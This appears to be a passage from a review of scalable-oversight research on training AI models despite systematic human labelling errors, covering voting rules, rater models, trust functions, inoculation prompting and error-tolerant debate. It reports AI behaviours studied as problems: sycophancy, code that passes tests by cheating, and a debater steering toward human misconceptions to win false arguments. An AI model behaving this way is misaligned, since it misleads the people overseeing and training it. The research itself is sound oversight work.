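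Rare errors take many more trusted labels to find. If a misconception affects one item in a hundred, a random sample of 100 trusted labels has a 37% chance of containing no such item. It takes about 300 labels to reduce that chance to 5%, and far more to estimate how often raters are wrong on those items. A developer who suspects a particular misconception can choose items that test for it, but can't do this for errors they haven't thought of.

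#### Choosing a voting rule

Hossain and colleagues tested whether about 100 trusted labels could help a panel of language models vote more accurately. On one dataset of 1,133 comparisons, the panel's majority was wrong 319 times. In 104 of those cases, removing one cluster of judges that shared errors made the majority correct, but knowing which cluster to remove for each item requires the true labels.

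They used the trusted labels to choose among four rules: majority vote, a 75% supermajority, a rule that discounts agreement between judges with correlated errors, and a rule that counts only support from outside a suspect group. On new items, this raised the accuracy of accepted verdicts by 0.12 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. On eight factual datasets, the procedure chose majority vote every time. A hundred trusted labels can therefore be enough to measure the errors a panel's judges share without identifying a voting rule that corrects them.

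#### Fewer but better labels

A developer could also spend the whole budget on trusted labels. If the cheap raters' errors are random, the choice depends on price. By the square law, a perfect expert is worth paying up to 6.25 times as much as a rater who errs 30% of the time on close decisions, but only 1.6 times as much as one who errs 10% of the time. If most cheap raters get a kind of item wrong, no number of their labels can replace the expert's for those items.

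Li and Cai calculated when combining flawed supervisors' labels with trusted labels beats using trusted labels alone. The flawed labels give the student a head start, but even the best combination of supervisors leaves some error that weighting can't remove. Learning from trusted labels alone has no such limit. Suppose the task amounts to estimating about 100 unknown quantities, each trusted label has a random error with variance 1, and the best combination of five supervisors leaves a squared error of 0.1. The flawed labels are then worth using until the developer has about 960 trusted ones.

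With Xu and colleagues' tissue images, a similar reversal occurred at a much smaller number of expert labels, somewhere between ten and a hundred. Li and Cai assume in their calculation that the trusted labels are used only to weight the supervisors, so also using them to correct the student directly might work better than either.

### Remedies that rely on assumptions about raters

Psychometric models of rater severity assume that raters differ from each other but are right as a group. The model that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used can't detect leniency that all raters share, since adding one point to every output's quality and to every rater's severity leaves all predicted ratings unchanged. It also can't separate harsh raters from weak outputs if two groups of raters never score the same outputs.

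Another approach accounts for what raters know. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater's choice is likely to reflect their real preferences. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than existing methods did.

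A simple version of such an adjustment would multiply the score difference by a number between 0 and 1 that is low when the rater knows little about the subject. At 0, the model treats the choice as a coin toss and learns nothing from it. This is right if raters who know little choose at random. But if raters who can't check the facts choose the more confident answer consistently, their choices still raise the scores of confident answers, only less strongly. Removing this effect would require knowing which kind of answer the raters favor.

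Weighting ratings by the rater's own confidence relies on a similar assumption, that people are less sure when they are wrong. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists as open questions whether training would improve with this weighting, with pooled ratings, or with discussion among raters. Recchia and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for caution, because online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when the answers were wrong, though less so than when they were right.

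#### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to overrule a mistaken majority without trusted labels. Each person answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more common than people predicted.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% say yes and predict on average that 90% of others will agree. The 40% who say no know that the mistake is common, so they predict on average that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82% for yes. Only 60% say yes, so the surprisingly popular answer is "no", which is correct.

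The predictions are a new kind of data, so this doesn't contradict the impossibility argument. They help because people who know the truth often know the misconception too, while people who hold the misconception seldom realise there is another view. Across questions on geography, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. It needs a minority of raters who know the right answer, so it fails when every rater makes the same error. It may also fail if the minority is wrong and knows its view is unpopular, as believers in a conspiracy theory often do.

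### Remedies that rely on assumptions about the error

A developer can instead try to predict which labels are wrong. *Trust Functions* does this for a small language model that supervises a larger one. The researchers had the supervisor answer questions with known answers, and trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each answer was right. They then applied this network to the supervisor's answers on other datasets, and trained the larger model only on the answers the network scored as most trustworthy.

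| Labels used to train the student | OLMo2-13B, supervised by a 1B model | Qwen3-14B, supervised by a 0.6B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Supervisor's labels, chosen at random | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Supervisor's most trusted labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

These are average accuracies on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In six of the eight combinations of models tested, the trusted labels worked at least as well as true ones. The benefit was smaller on competition maths, where only 69% of the selected labels were right. Qwen3-8B scored 26.6% when trained on them, compared with 26.0% when trained on randomly chosen labels and 27.4% when trained on true ones.

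The method assumes that the signs of a wrong answer are the same on the new questions as on the old ones. It still worked when only the questions changed, but got worse when the format changed too, for example from multiple choice to chess puzzles. It still needs trusted labels, but on an easier task. The confidence loss needs no trusted labels, but it assumes that the student's judgment is already better than the supervisor's. Neither approach has been shown to catch human misconceptions, and developers can't read a human rater's internal activations.

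#### Asking for the error during training

If developers can describe the error, they can train a model on the flawed data without correcting it. Two papers from 2025, by Wichers and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues, call this method *inoculation prompting*. During training, developers add an instruction to the prompt that explicitly requests the unwanted behaviour, such as agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong. They leave the instruction out after training.

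A model that is told to agree with the user can produce the erroneous answers just by following the instruction, so training on them should do little to change how it behaves without the instruction. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the model wrote in English but still in capitals. Wichers and colleagues applied the method to more realistic problems, including sycophancy and programs that pass tests by cheating. It reduced the unwanted behaviour and largely preserved what the models were meant to learn.

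The developer needs to know what the wrong labels have in common, but not which labels are wrong. The method is therefore suitable for known habits, such as a preference for agreement, but can't correct an error nobody has noticed. Training a model to follow an instruction to misbehave could also make it more willing to misbehave when a user asks.

### Debates that tolerate some errors

A more ambitious proposal is to reach conclusions that don't depend on people's systematic errors, even when nobody can locate those errors. It builds on *debate*, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers to a hard question. They break the dispute into smaller questions until they reach ones a person can answer. If people are systematically wrong about some of these smaller questions, a debater can steer the argument toward those and win with a false conclusion.

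In a post for UK AISI, Hilton and Irving assume only that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions. In their debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may pick up to a share ε of the questions and replace the human answers to them with any he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such replacement.

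Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule 100 answers. If Alice's case depends on a single human judgment, Bob overrules it and wins. But if she has 101 lines of evidence, each sufficient alone and none sharing a question with another, Bob can't spoil them all, and neither can real human errors on any 100 questions.

Bob's set of questions would be far too large to write down, so Hilton and Irving suggest freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. Whenever the debate reaches a human judgment, Cliff decides whether to reject it, and he is reset each time so that he can't adapt. Sampling random questions shows whether he rejects more than ε of them. But Cliff must work out in advance which judgments will matter, and that could be very hard.

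#### Can anyone measure the share of errors?

The share ε depends on which questions one counts. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could lead them to strange questions that all fall within that 1%. Hilton and Irving point out that developers can observe which questions the debates produce, but would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

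A commenter on the post raised the more basic objection that no experiment can measure ε for many of the questions that matter, because there are no correct answers to compare with people's answers. The reply suggested that, where more effort gives better answers, a team of experts could spend longer on a sample of questions to estimate roughly how often ordinary judges are wrong. Otherwise, it suggested, developers could raise ε until the debates stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly.

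The first option also relies on trusted labels, and it misses any error that the experts share. The second finds the largest ε at which debate remains useful, but that could be smaller than the share of questions people get wrong. In that case the guarantee wouldn't apply, and the procedure wouldn't detect this.

The same commenter doubted that many important statements have arguments that survive. If a question concerns one particular computer program, the relevant human judgments may cover only a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could overrule every one. Alice would then lose even when she was right, unless she could prove her claim without relying on people. The protocol works best when many unrelated judgments support the same conclusion, and there may be few of these for novel research questions.
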